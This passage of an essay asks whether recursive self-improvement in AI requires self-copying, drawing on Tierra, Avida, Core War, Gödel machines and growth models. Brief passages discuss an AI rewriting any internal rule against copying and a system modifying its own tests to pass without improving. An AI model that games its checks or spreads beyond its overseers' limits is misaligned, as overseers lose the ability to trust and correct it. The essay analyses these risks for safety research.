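This definition is easy to satisfy. For example, if the goal is to output large numbers, the i-th version can output i × t and, to produce the next version, print its own code with i raised by one. This is de Blanc's machine, except that the model number now affects the output. Its outputs grow for ever, but its method of improvement, adding one, never gets better, so it doesn't achieve RSI in the sense defined in the first section. Mahoney also proved that the complexity of the n-th version of any such program grows no faster than log n.

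A poster named Denis objected the next day that there is no real difference between a program and its data, so "rewriting itself" is an illusion. His example was a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program seems to rewrite itself because its list of pending moves changes as it runs, but the code that produces the list stays fixed. Mahoney agreed and admitted that his definitions did not distinguish recursive self-improvement from an ordinary program that does better when it has more time.

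He then tried to define an RSI system as one that uses no outside information that wasn't available at the start. Its agents must also know the goal, how to compute it, and how to test whether they or their offspring are getting closer to it. He counted books on how to write books and computer-aided design of faster computers as possible examples. He excluded machine learning, human education, economic development and evolution, partly because the agents in them have different goals from the system as a whole. For instance, animals want to eat and stay alive, while evolution favours whatever reproduces best.

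His examples don't fit the definition well. One was accumulating knowledge about how to accumulate knowledge, but most knowledge comes from observation, which is impossible for a closed system, one that receives no outside information. In October, Denis suggested that self-improvement should instead mean solving problems with less time and memory. A closed system could do that, since doing so requires better methods rather than more information.

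People now use the term RSI much more loosely than Mahoney did. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds general agreement that RSI means feedback from a model's capabilities to improvements in models. Some writers apply the term to any such feedback, and others only to feedback that is strong enough. Both usages allow outside information, so Mahoney's logarithmic limit doesn't apply to most of what people now call RSI.

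The limit does bear on whether RSI could take place in a system isolated from the internet, people and other AIs, a question Yampolskiy left open. Such a system could find faster algorithms and prove new theorems from the axioms it already has. But if somebody outside tossed a coin, neither the system nor any successor it built could work out how the coin landed.

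## Copying with variation and selection

A line of self-copying programs can improve through random copying errors. Most errors do harm, but one may happen to help the copy reproduce. That copy will then leave more descendants than its relatives, and they will inherit the change. This is Darwinian evolution, the one route to improvement that plainly requires replication.

### The conditions for evolution

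In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness, meaning that some variants reproduce more than others. Offspring must also inherit the variations, or selection in one generation would not affect the next.

Replication preserves and multiplies a useful change, so thousands of programs can start from it in the search for the next one. Variation supplies new things to try. A quine copies itself perfectly and so will never evolve. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) call a machine that only makes faithful copies a "standard" replicator, and one whose offspring can inherit changes and evolve an "evolvable" replicator. Differences in fitness give the process a direction, because if every variant left the same number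 of offspring, a useful change would be no more likely to spread than a useless one.

Evolution requires replication but not, strictly, self-replication. In most simulations of evolution, as the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991) pointed out in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the evolving objects are data, and the simulator copies the ones that survive. Ray wanted self-replication because whatever does the copying also determines what counts as success. A programmer who writes a simulator to do the copying has to choose the criteria for success in advance. If the programs copy themselves, any trick that produces more copies will succeed, including tricks the programmer never thought of.

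### Tierra

Ray's system, Tierra, was a simulated computer whose memory held 60,000 instructions. He started it with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. The ancestor measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size, copied itself into the block one instruction at a time, and started the copy running. When the memory was 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, starting with those that were old or had made many errors. Ray wrote that there would be no evolution without mutations at the outset, so he had the system flip bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

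Parasites could arise from a change to a single bit. One pattern of instructions marked the beginning of the ancestor's copying routine, and another marked the end of the whole program. A mutation could turn the first pattern into the second, so that the program measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine and couldn't reproduce alone. But Tierra allowed programs to run code in one another's memory, so the offspring reproduced by running their neighbours' copying routines.

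An arms race followed that Ray had not written into the system. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evaded the resistance. "Hyper-parasites" took control of the parasites' processors, used them to make more hyper-parasites, and drove the parasites extinct. Later, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves, and cheats of 27 instructions exploited them.

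Programs that reproduced without a host also improved. Ray (1996) reports in *compact code* that the smallest had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Another, 36 instructions long, copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, a technique called loop unrolling. According to Ray (1995), it used six processor cycles to copy each instruction, compared with ten for the ancestor. *INCREASING COMPLEXITY*, a page on Ray's website, describes this as a much more complex algorithm in less than half the space.

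These are large improvements in copying speed. The programs also became better at exploiting one another, but Tierra gave no advantage to programs that solved any other kind of problem, and Ray describes none that did.

Two of Ray's Tierra communities died out after their programs had grown to roughly ten times the ancestor's length while the mutation rate stayed the same. At his usual rates, copying an 80-instruction program introduces an error at most about 8 per cent of the time, but copying a 1,000-instruction program introduces between 0.4 and 1 error on average. Ray suggested that the genomes had "melted", because hardly any program could produce offspring like itself. Selection can provide some protection against copying errors. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes "survival of the flattest", in which slow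 replicators that tolerate errors beat faster, more fragile ones when mutation rates are high.

### Avida and the hardest function

Lenski and colleagues studied how evolution could produce a complex ability other than copying. They used Avida, a later system in which each program has its own memory. Every population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program of 50 instructions; 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. A program got extra running time, and so could reproduce sooner, if it read in 32-bit strings and correctly computed any of nine logical functions on them.

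The hardest function was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Computing it multiplied a program's running speed by 32, while computing the easiest functions doubled it. The language had one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs a 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Computing EQU took at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions and didn't copy itself.

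Each run lasted about 16,000 generations, as measured by the ancestor's speed of reproduction. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row had copying, mutation and a large reward for success. They also tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions. They failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which a program could build EQU. This fits Yudkowsky's measure of distance, in which the difficulties of successive steps multiply unless each step looks like progress.

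But some useful steps lowered fitness at first. In one population the researchers traced in detail, EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The step just before EQU disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer compute EQU. A program that edited its only copy and kept only immediately helpful changes would have rejected the step. A population can tolerate such losses because thousands of other members still have the undamaged code.

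Unlike Ray's programs, Avida's programs did get better at solving problems. But the researchers had chosen the nine problems and rewarded solutions with extra running time. A program that could compute EQU had no method for working out a tenth function, so its descendants would also have had to acquire that ability through mutation and selection. Avida therefore shows that self-copying programs can acquire complex abilities, but not that they become general problem-solvers.

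### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first replicators by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead began with a "soup" of 131,072 random 64-byte strings. In every round they joined strings in pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. Their main language was an extension of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. It had ten instructions, two of which copied a byte to another location, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner.

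The researchers gave the programs no goal or reward. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation, because the programs still rewrote one another. The results depended heavily on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long, and none appeared by itself in billions of executions.

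Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and not from random initial code or mutation. An overlapping team at Google has since undermined that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that runs a program beside random partners over several generations and checks whether it keeps reproducing. This let them spot the first replicator without waiting for a takeover:

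| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with useful bytes made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, but a replicator can't take over without it. If every program mutates separately, a replicator may appear, but it can't copy itself over its neighbours, so it remains a single string among thousands until another mutation destroys it.

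Later improvements were again mostly in copying. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, the first successful replicators copied themselves a little at a time. More robust ones, which used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory, usually replaced them. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programs could not change the rules by which the computer ran them. It also discusses Nils Aall Barricelli's experiments of the 1950s, in which the local rules of interaction played a larger part.

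### Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, is a test closer to problem-solving. Players write programs called warriors, which share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. The last one running wins. A warrior can, for example, plant instructions that crash an opponent or copy itself to many places at once. Because the memory doesn't separate code from data, warriors can rewrite themselves and each other.

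Ray thought that Core War programs could replicate but probably not evolve, because random changes nearly always break them. By his count, some versions of the game's language have about 10¹¹ instructions, counting the numbers attached to them. He gave Tierra's language 32, partly to make useful mutations more likely.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, avoided this difficulty by using a language model to make the changes. In each round, their algorithm prompts the model for altered versions of stored warriors, tests them in battle, and keeps the best of each behavioural type. The winner of the round must do well against the champions of all earlier rounds. A single round produced specialists that together could beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written warriors, although a typical specialist beat only about 28 per cent of them. With more rounds, the new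 warriors performed better against human-written warriors they had not fought before.

The warriors thus became more general, at least within one game. Some also copy themselves as a tactic during battle, but this plays no part in their evolution. The algorithm stores the warriors, has the language model alter them, and decides which to keep, so they evolve by replication without needing to self-replicate. Neither the algorithm nor the language model improves from one round to the next.

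### Leitl and the Singularity Institute

Several members of the mailing lists expected evolution to go much further than this. In August 1999, members of the Extropians list were discussing how to use other people's computers to search for large primes. Eugene Leitl thought this a waste and preferred an open-ended contest among programs that would breed and evolve as machine code, which he called "much more rewarding (and, admittedly, dangerous)". He warned that crashes were inevitable if such code ran outside a virtual machine. Ray had confined Tierra to a simulated computer partly for safety, because evolving programs loose on real machines could become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

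By October 2000 Leitl was arguing for restraint, a position he said he had not previously dreamt of holding. He asked the Singularity Institute to keep checking that it would end up with what it was trying to build, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms. Brian Atkins, its director, answered that the institute had no plans to use them and should be the least of Leitl's worries.

Leitl replied two days later that he was glad to hear it, but that evolution might come in "via the back door" once code was rewriting code. He didn't see the institute as a major threat, because it had few resources and had banned evolutionary methods. He was more worried about military research and about people who might release evolving programs onto the internet.

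The warning that a ban on evolutionary methods would be hard to keep is partly right. A program that makes several altered versions of itself, tests them and builds on the best meets all of Dennett's conditions for evolution, whatever its designers call it. By that standard, Perry's solver was already evolving in 1984, although it chose its changes from menus instead of making them at random. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent, openly combines self-modification with evolution. But a program that works out a change, proves that it will help and then installs it doesn't need a population of variants. The ban would be hard to keep only if the program had to find its improvements by trial and error.

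Leitl thought it would have to. In the same message, he wrote that there was no way to evaluate an AI's alterations to itself without an "external authority (former self, or a number of others)". If an AI keeps its former self to evaluate the new one, there are two versions of it. But the external authority could also be a set of test problems or a proof checker, neither of which is a copy of the AI.

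### Does evolution count as self-improvement?

Improvements in Tierra appear only in a program's descendants, so a single program doesn't improve itself. The population as a whole did improve, in that its average copying speed rose. But in Tierra and Avida the simulator caused most of the changes by introducing random errors, so it is a stretch to say that the population modified itself. The soups without mutation are a better example of self-modification, because the programs in them made every change to one another's code.

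The selection process raises a further doubt. It acts from outside the program, which is why Mahoney excluded genetic algorithms from RSI, and it doesn't itself improve, which is why Yudkowsky called evolution weak self-improvement. Both descriptions fit Avida, where the researchers fixed the table of rewards in advance. They fit Tierra less well, because a program's success depended heavily on its neighbours, so each new parasite or defence changed the conditions for the others. In *Digital Red Queen*, too, every champion made the next test harder. But harder tests didn't improve the methods of producing variants, which stayed as the researchers had set them.

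Evolution can also alter those methods if programs inherit them. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, tested this in Avida with two environments, each of which rewarded tasks that the other penalised. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common program from each population and examined every variant that differed from it by one or two instructions, more than three million in all. When the environment had switched about every 30 generations, a median of about 45,800 variants were perfectly suited to the opposite environment. When it had stayed constant, the median was one or none. The populations from the switching environment had moved to a region of program space where a single mutation could often adapt a program to the opposite environment.

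In further runs, each program inherited its parent's mutation rate with a slight random change. From a starting rate of 0.001 errors per instruction copied, the rate fell to about 0.000007 in a constant environment but stayed near 0.0009 when the environment switched every 30 generations. The higher rate helped with unfamiliar problems. In an environment with 127 new tasks, populations from the switching environment evolved to perform a median of 42, compared with 30 for populations that started from the original ancestor. When the researchers transplanted the evolved mutation rates into other programs, the differences in adaptation transferred too.

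These populations had become better at improving, which Yudkowsky's description of natural selection doesn't allow for. But the gain was modest, and it came from keeping errors frequent, not from choosing better changes. Selection also doesn't reliably favour such gains. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008), an earlier Avida study, found that populations adapted best over the long run with about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. When the rate could evolve, it ended up orders of magnitude lower, even in populations that had started above the best rate.

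To find out why, they pitted programs with the best long-term mutation rate against otherwise identical programs that never mutated. The latter won all 50 contests in fewer than 40 generations because they had no harmful mutations. In simplified environments where every step towards a better program was itself an improvement, mutation rates evolved close to the optimum. The rates stayed far below it when a population had to pass through several worse versions to reach a better one, which is also where a high rate would have been most useful.

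Clune and colleagues got the same result when they varied the environment. The later study by Kumawat and colleagues seems to conflict with this because the two teams looked for different error rates. Clune and colleagues looked for the one that produced the fittest programs in the long run, while Kumawat and colleagues looked for the one that produced the most variants suited to the opposite environment. The second rate was about 0.0018 errors per instruction, or 0.18 per program, and the evolved rate was about half of that. Switching the environment every 30 generations made variation useful soon enough for selection to preserve it. Natural selection can act only on existing differences in reproduction, whereas an intelligent designer could accept a loss now for a gain a thousand generations later.

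## Is self-copying necessary? The arguments, premise by premise

Natural selection requires programs that multiply, but a program that works out its own improvements doesn't need a population. If such a program must still be able to copy itself, the most plausible reason is that making a better version of a program takes the same abilities as making an identical one.

### The argument for necessity

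None of the SL4 posters quoted earlier set out this argument, so the following is a reconstruction, put as strongly as possible:

1. A system that improves itself must produce a changed version of itself.
2. To do so, it must hold a complete description of itself and be able to write it out.
3. A system that can write out a changed version can also write out an unchanged one.
4. Therefore, every self-improving system can replicate itself.

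The conclusion is about an ability, which a system might have but never use. It would still matter a great deal, because anyone who built a self-improving AI would know that the AI could also spread.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the nearest published argument in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They consider a system that can compute and carry out any prescribed edit to any region of its own source code, leaving the rest unchanged. If the edit is empty, the new version must match the old one symbol for symbol, so the system must be able to produce its own complete source. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself as one of its parts, so the system must store its description in a form it can expand, as a quine does.

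Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained RSI requires "introspection", meaning that a system can simulate and evaluate its own operation. They don't conclude that self-improvement depends on replication, and they consider physical self-replication irrelevant to language models. But their reasoning about the empty edit supports the reconstructed argument, because a system that can produce its own source can copy itself wherever it can run that source.

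### Must the improved system be a version of the old one?

After several rounds of RSI, little of the original source code may be left. Yampolskiy noticed that this makes it unclear what "self" refers to, and suggested that RSI could stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement". On that reading, a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued, in Yampolskiy's summary, that if each AI can produce a slightly more capable one, repeating the step enough times leads to superintelligence. Chalmers assumed that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design AIs, but he did not need to assume that any AI copies itself.

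A language model could take such a step by writing the program that trains a better successor. That program might be a few thousand lines long, and running it would produce the successor's weights. To write it, the first model wouldn't need to read any of its own weights, which might number in the hundreds of billions.

A defender of the argument could reply that building a different system isn't *self*-improvement. On that reading, the premise that a self-improver must produce a changed version of itself is true by definition. But the argument then no longer covers RSI as Favaro and Clark define it, since they require only that an AI design and develop its own successor.

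### Must it hold a complete description of itself?

The sorting program in the first section changed one number and had no description of the rest of its code. A program could improve its method of improvement in the same way. Suppose it stores its rules for choosing what to try next in a table. It could test changes to the table and keep those that help it find improvements faster, without having to read anything outside the table.

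The reasoning about the empty edit doesn't apply to a program that edits itself in place. In the model used by Zhang and colleagues, each program writes out a complete successor that then replaces it, so an empty edit requires a full copy. A program that edits itself in place can make an empty edit by doing nothing. To put the number 128 into memory cell 40, it needs the address and the number, but not the contents of the other cells. A self-improver also doesn't need to be able to make every possible edit, since a system that could rewrite only nine-tenths of its code might still improve enormously.

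The system may also get its description from outside. Zhang and colleagues accept that their theorem fails if an operator feeds a model its own weights, or if the hardware has an instruction for reading a program's code. They say such a system isn't autonomous because it still depends on external support. By that standard most software isn't autonomous, since an ordinary program can read its own file from the disk. In a laboratory, an AI might ask for a change to line 212 of its code and leave a version-control system to store the result. A complete description would exist, but the laboratory would hold it and do any copying.

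Zhang and colleagues also exclude blind changes such as random mutations, because the system doesn't compute them. They associate blind change with degeneration, but selection produced improvements from random errors in Tierra and Avida. The programs in both had to replicate, so they don't show that a system can improve without copying. But a single program could change itself at random and undo any change that made it worse.

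Editing in place is awkward when a program has to replace the code that is doing the editing. If it overwrites the instruction it is about to execute with arbitrary content, it will probably crash. Zhang and colleagues describe a safe procedure with three steps:

1. Write the new code into an unused part of the program, where it does nothing yet.
2. Change the setting that determines where execution starts, so that the new code takes over.
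3. Overwrite the old code, which is now idle.

A program can replace its own editing code by writing new code alongside the old, switching to the new code, and then deleting the old. For a while the program contains two sets of editing code, but the new set is not a copy of the old one.

### Can a system that writes changes also write copies?

Making a copy may take resources that editing doesn't. A 40-kilobyte program in a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory can overwrite itself piece by piece, but it has no room for a second copy. An AI agent might have permission to edit its own files but not to start another machine. A large model needs many specialised chips to run, and being able to adjust its weights wouldn't give it a second set to run a copy on.

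These examples are weaker than they look, because self-replication means producing a working copy *given a suitable environment*. A defender can argue that a suitable environment includes extra memory, permissions and chips, and that all of these systems could replicate if they had them. That is fair up to a point, but if the environment can include anything, it can include a copy command, and then any text file, such as a shopping list, counts as self-replicating.

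A harder case is a system that can't read part of itself. Suppose a chip executes 500 instructions that no program can inspect. These instructions start an AI's search routine, which sits in ordinary memory and can rewrite itself. The AI could keep getting better at finding improvements, which is RSI, but it couldn't write out a complete copy of itself. It might work out what the hidden instructions do by experiment, but it wouldn't need to do so to improve.

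This refutes the argument if the 500 instructions are part of the AI, because the AI can then improve recursively without being able to replicate. If they are part of its environment, as the Python interpreter is for a quine, the AI can copy itself to another chip of the same kind. So the claim that every self-improver can replicate holds here only if we count whatever the system can't read as part of its environment.

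The difference between editing and copying also matters for control. A laboratory might want an AI to improve itself but not to spread. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a program of the kind they describe can rewrite all of its own code, no rule inside that code is permanently safe from rewriting. The laboratory would therefore need something outside the program to enforce a ban on copying, such as an operating system that blocks a second instance from starting but still lets the AI edit itself in place.

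### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for a machine that rewrites itself in place. The machine can replace any part of its own program, but only after proving that the replacement is useful. It has a single life, and its usual goal is to maximize the reward it expects in the time remaining.

The Gödel machine's initial program, p, has two parts that run side by side. One interacts with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of p. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the resources that computation uses, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, the goal, and p itself. p can contain its own description without circularity because, as Schmidhuber points out, "some software may include a program that can print the software".

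The proof searcher runs short programs that construct proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. In round i, it divides 2ⁱ steps among the techniques in proportion to their initial probabilities, skipping any whose share is less than one step. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets 1 step in round 3, 2 in round 4 and 1,024 in round 13. The searcher clears each technique's temporary results before running the next. More probable techniques get more time, but every technique eventually gets as much as it needs.

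A technique can also propose a rewriting program, called `switchprog`. It then tries to prove a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

```
expected reward if switchprog takes over at time t
        >  expected reward if p carries on searching
```

When a technique succeeds, a checking routine confirms that time t hasn't passed. It changes a particular bit from 0 to 1, waits until t, and hands control to `switchprog`. The machine has no other way to change that bit or start `switchprog`. The new program can then overwrite any part of p, including the proof searcher.

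The comparison with further searching stops the machine from accepting the first improvement it finds when waiting would be better. Suppose one rewrite would gain 10 units of reward but delete the proof searcher, while further searching would lead to another rewrite that gains a net 15 units. Switching now would be worth less than waiting, so if the axioms are true, the machine can't prove the target theorem for the first rewrite. Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, but only relative to the machine's axioms, goal and initial search method.

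Some target theorems could be easy to prove. To justify making part of its proof searcher twice as fast, the machine only has to show that the faster searcher will save more time than the rewrite takes, which doesn't require calculating its lifetime reward. It would then find later rewrites sooner, so it would have improved its ability to improve.

The Gödel machine never has to make a second copy of itself. Under the strict rule, it wouldn't even replace its program with an identical one, because it would gain nothing. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed rule, with "≥" in place of ">", that allows any change the machine can prove won't make things worse. He says a machine with a life of 100 years might spend ten of them building faster hardware, if it could prove that the result would be worth the time. Its self-improvement might lead it to make copies for the same reason, but wouldn't require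 them.

This is a counterexample to the claim that RSI logically requires copying. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that every self-improver has the *ability* to copy itself, because the machine contains a description of its initial program and could presumably print it. Its access to its current state is less complete. Schmidhuber notes that some values, such as the pointer to the current instruction, change while the machine is reading them.

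The design is seriously limited because the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that if no provably good rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. Humans, however, often adopt changes that they have tested but haven't proved useful.

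A machine would also have difficulty verifying its own reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers an agent that is about to modify itself and tries to establish that whatever it proves afterwards will be true. It can't establish this even for its present reasoning, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. One remedy might be to restrict which parts of its code the agent can rewrite. The paper describes the problem as much harder when the agent hands over to a separate second agent. An exact copy wouldn't avoid the problem, since it would reason from the same axioms.

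### Trying changes on a copy

Engineers can rarely prove that an edit will work, so they test it. If a system edits its only copy and each edit has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it beyond repair, it has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 edits. If it tries each edit on a copy first, a bad edit wastes only the time spent testing it. This is the strongest practical reason to expect copying in any real process of self-improvement, and it is why Perry kept his doctor intact while altering the patient.

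Recent systems rely on tests too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) contrasts the Gödel machine, which requires a proof, with systems such as AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose an intermediate system that replaces the proof with a statistical certificate and separates the process that suggests changes from the one that confirms them. It also limits the risk of error across the whole series of changes.

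That overall limit matters when a system tries many changes. If it tests 200 useless changes and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, it will accept about ten. To keep the total risk to 5 per cent, it could allow each test only a 0.025 per cent chance of error, but it would need longer tests or miss more real improvements. Wu and colleagues present this as a trade-off between accepting bad changes, missing good ones and the effort of verification.

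*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no algorithm can certify improvement for every possible program. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. The paper avoids this problem by limiting the time for each evaluation and the number of proposed changes. A test on a copy is limited in the same way, so it may show that the new version did better on the tasks tested in the time allowed, but not that it always will.

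Copying a program may also be easier than reproducing the environment needed to test it. Schmidhuber points out that if a machine's reward depends on its behaviour over its whole lifetime, a full test of one program takes that entire lifetime. A second machine would help only if it had a similar environment. It is easy to give a copy of a chess program another board, but a copy of a household robot would need another household, preferably with owners who react in the same way. Schmidhuber's machine replaces such tests with proofs about what would happen.

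A system can also test changes without making a full copy of itself. It can time one routine in isolation, as the sorting program does. It can run the changed program in a simulator for a limited number of steps, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, although the simulated program is itself a temporary version of the system. Or it can make the change in place and keep a record of what it overwrote.

Schmidhuber and his colleagues used the last of these methods in the 1990s, in their success-story algorithm. The learner changes its own program as it runs, including the parts that make the changes. From time to time, the algorithm checks whether reward has come in faster since each change, and undoes any change that fails this test. Suppose a learner has earned 2 units an hour over its whole life, 3 an hour since change A, and 2.5 an hour since the later change B. The algorithm keeps A and undoes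 B. Schmidhuber reports that such learners solved a complex task through self-modification alone, in an environment with far more possible states than most in the literature. Undoing a change requires a copy of the overwritten code, which may be only a few instructions long.

This method wouldn't help if a change broke the undoing routine, so a complete backup is still safer. But an operating system or a laboratory can make the backup, and it should be left to them because a system that can modify its own backups might damage those too with a faulty change. If it can modify its tests, it may learn to pass them without improving, much as one of EURISKO's heuristics got itself credited with the discoveries of others. The argument for testing on a copy therefore shows why copies are useful, but not why a self-improving system should be able to make them.

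### Copies as research labour

Copies can also do research. If an AI is as good as a human AI researcher, a company can have thousands of copies work on the next version. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) helps separate this benefit of copying from that of improvement. As the first section mentioned, the paper says machines "self-replicate" once production is fully automated and "self-improve" once research is.

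In their simplest model, each machine can build A new machines a year. Suppose there are 100 machines, none wears out, and all build more machines. If A stays at 1, their number doubles every year, to 200, 400 and 800. If research raises A to 2 in the second year and 3 in the third, there will be 200, 600 and then 2,400. Replication alone gives exponential growth, and improvement makes the growth rate rise.

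In this model, the economy as a whole replicates its machinery, but no individual machine has to copy itself. One factory can make chips, another motors, and a third can assemble the robots that staff all three. Research can also be automated while people still do the production work, in which case the machines self-improve without self-replicating in this collective sense.

How much automated research would speed up progress depends on two numbers in a standard growth equation:

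```
growth rate of technology  ∝  (level of technology)^(−β) × (research effort)^λ
```

The larger β is, the harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. λ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; if it is 0.5, they make progress only about 41 per cent faster. When automated research effort grows in proportion to technology, progress speeds itself up if λ is larger than β. Trammell and Korinek collect several estimates of the ratio:

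| Field of research | λ/β |
|---|---|
| The economy as a whole | about 1/3 |
| The same, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | about 3/5 |
| Efficiency of AI software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The estimates for software and semiconductors leave out possible contributions from other fields, so they may be too high. At the economy-wide ratio of 1/3, automating research would raise long-run growth but would not make it explosive.

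As a larger share of the population has gone into research, the average ability of researchers has fallen. A company can add AI researchers without this decline by running more copies of its best model, an advantage Trammell and Korinek discuss under the heading "Copies of Einstein". The ratio of 3/5 may therefore suit AI better than 1/3, although it is still below 1.

The number of copies could be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain in both ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of those chips had doubled about every ten months for six years.

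However, more copies don't always mean faster progress. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra researchers have to wait, which limits the rate of progress however many there are. They may also run out of information that only real-world activity can provide. And a company can spend its computing power on one larger system instead of many copies. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, but an AI doesn't have this limit, so Trammell and Korinek suggest that returns to research may diminish more slowly when systems become larger and not just more numerous.

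Some definitions of automated research assume copying. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), which Cunningham quotes, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden imagine an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that match the researcher's ability and think 30 times as fast. A company with 100 researchers would then have 3,000 AI systems doing as much thinking as 90,000 people.

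If λ is 0.5, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only about 5.5 times, but thinking 30 times as fast could speed it up by the full 30 times, because it also speeds up thoughts that depend on earlier ones. The total would then be about 164 times, not 900, and less still if the researchers had to wait for experiments to run. Identical researchers might also be less useful than varied ones. A December 2025 forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, also quoted by Cunningham, uses the same two factors of 30 but requires expertise diverse enough to replace top researchers whose skills complement one another.

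Davidson and Houlden's scenario starts with 30 systems per researcher, so we can't use it to determine whether RSI would be possible without those systems. The AI also doesn't have to create them, because the company can start all 3,000 from a stored file, just as it starts copies of its models for customers.

### When computing power is fixed

Suppose a data centre has room for 1,024 copies of an AI researcher and starts with one. If the number of copies doubles every hour, the data centre will be full after ten hours, and an eleventh doubling would need another data centre. Each copy is no better at research than the original and uses just as much computing power.

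Now suppose the 1,024 copies spend a year finding a way to run the AI on half as much computing power. The data centre then has room for 2,048. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett describe this loop in a 2025 essay that Cunningham quotes: on a fixed stock of computing power, AI researchers improve their own algorithms, which makes room for more AI researchers. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder each halving is than the one before. If the copies work in parallel without any loss, the times are:

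| Copies at work | Time to the next halving, if each takes 1.5 times the work of the last | Time to the next halving, if each takes 3 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2,048 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 4,096 | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| 8,192 | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |

Each halving doubles the number of researchers. If each halving takes less than twice the work of the last, progress accelerates until the software is close to the greatest possible efficiency. If it takes more than twice the work, each halving takes longer than the last, even though more copies are at work. This threshold is lower when the copies cooperate imperfectly. If doubling the number of copies speeds up research by only 41 per cent, progress slows even when each halving takes only 1.5 times the work of the last, with successive halvings taking 12, 12.7 and 13.5 months.

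Evidence from AI software favours acceleration, though not decisively. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimate that the computing power needed for many AI abilities has roughly halved every year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than this efficiency has, which is why the ratio for software in the earlier table is above 1. But those researchers also had increasing computing power for experiments, which a fixed data centre would not provide.

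The company could also use the computing power it saves to run the original 1,024 researchers twice as fast, if the hardware allows. That would work at least as well as doubling their number, since faster researchers don't need to divide the work any further. But a single instance can only run so fast, and a data centre contains thousands of chips that work in parallel, so the simplest way to use all the chips is to run many copies.

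## What AI systems since 2023 show

Companies normally copy their AI models, but researchers have recently tested whether language models can make working copies of themselves. Some can, but the copies are no better than the originals. Other researchers have built systems that improve their own code but rely on ordinary software to make copies.

### Copying without improving

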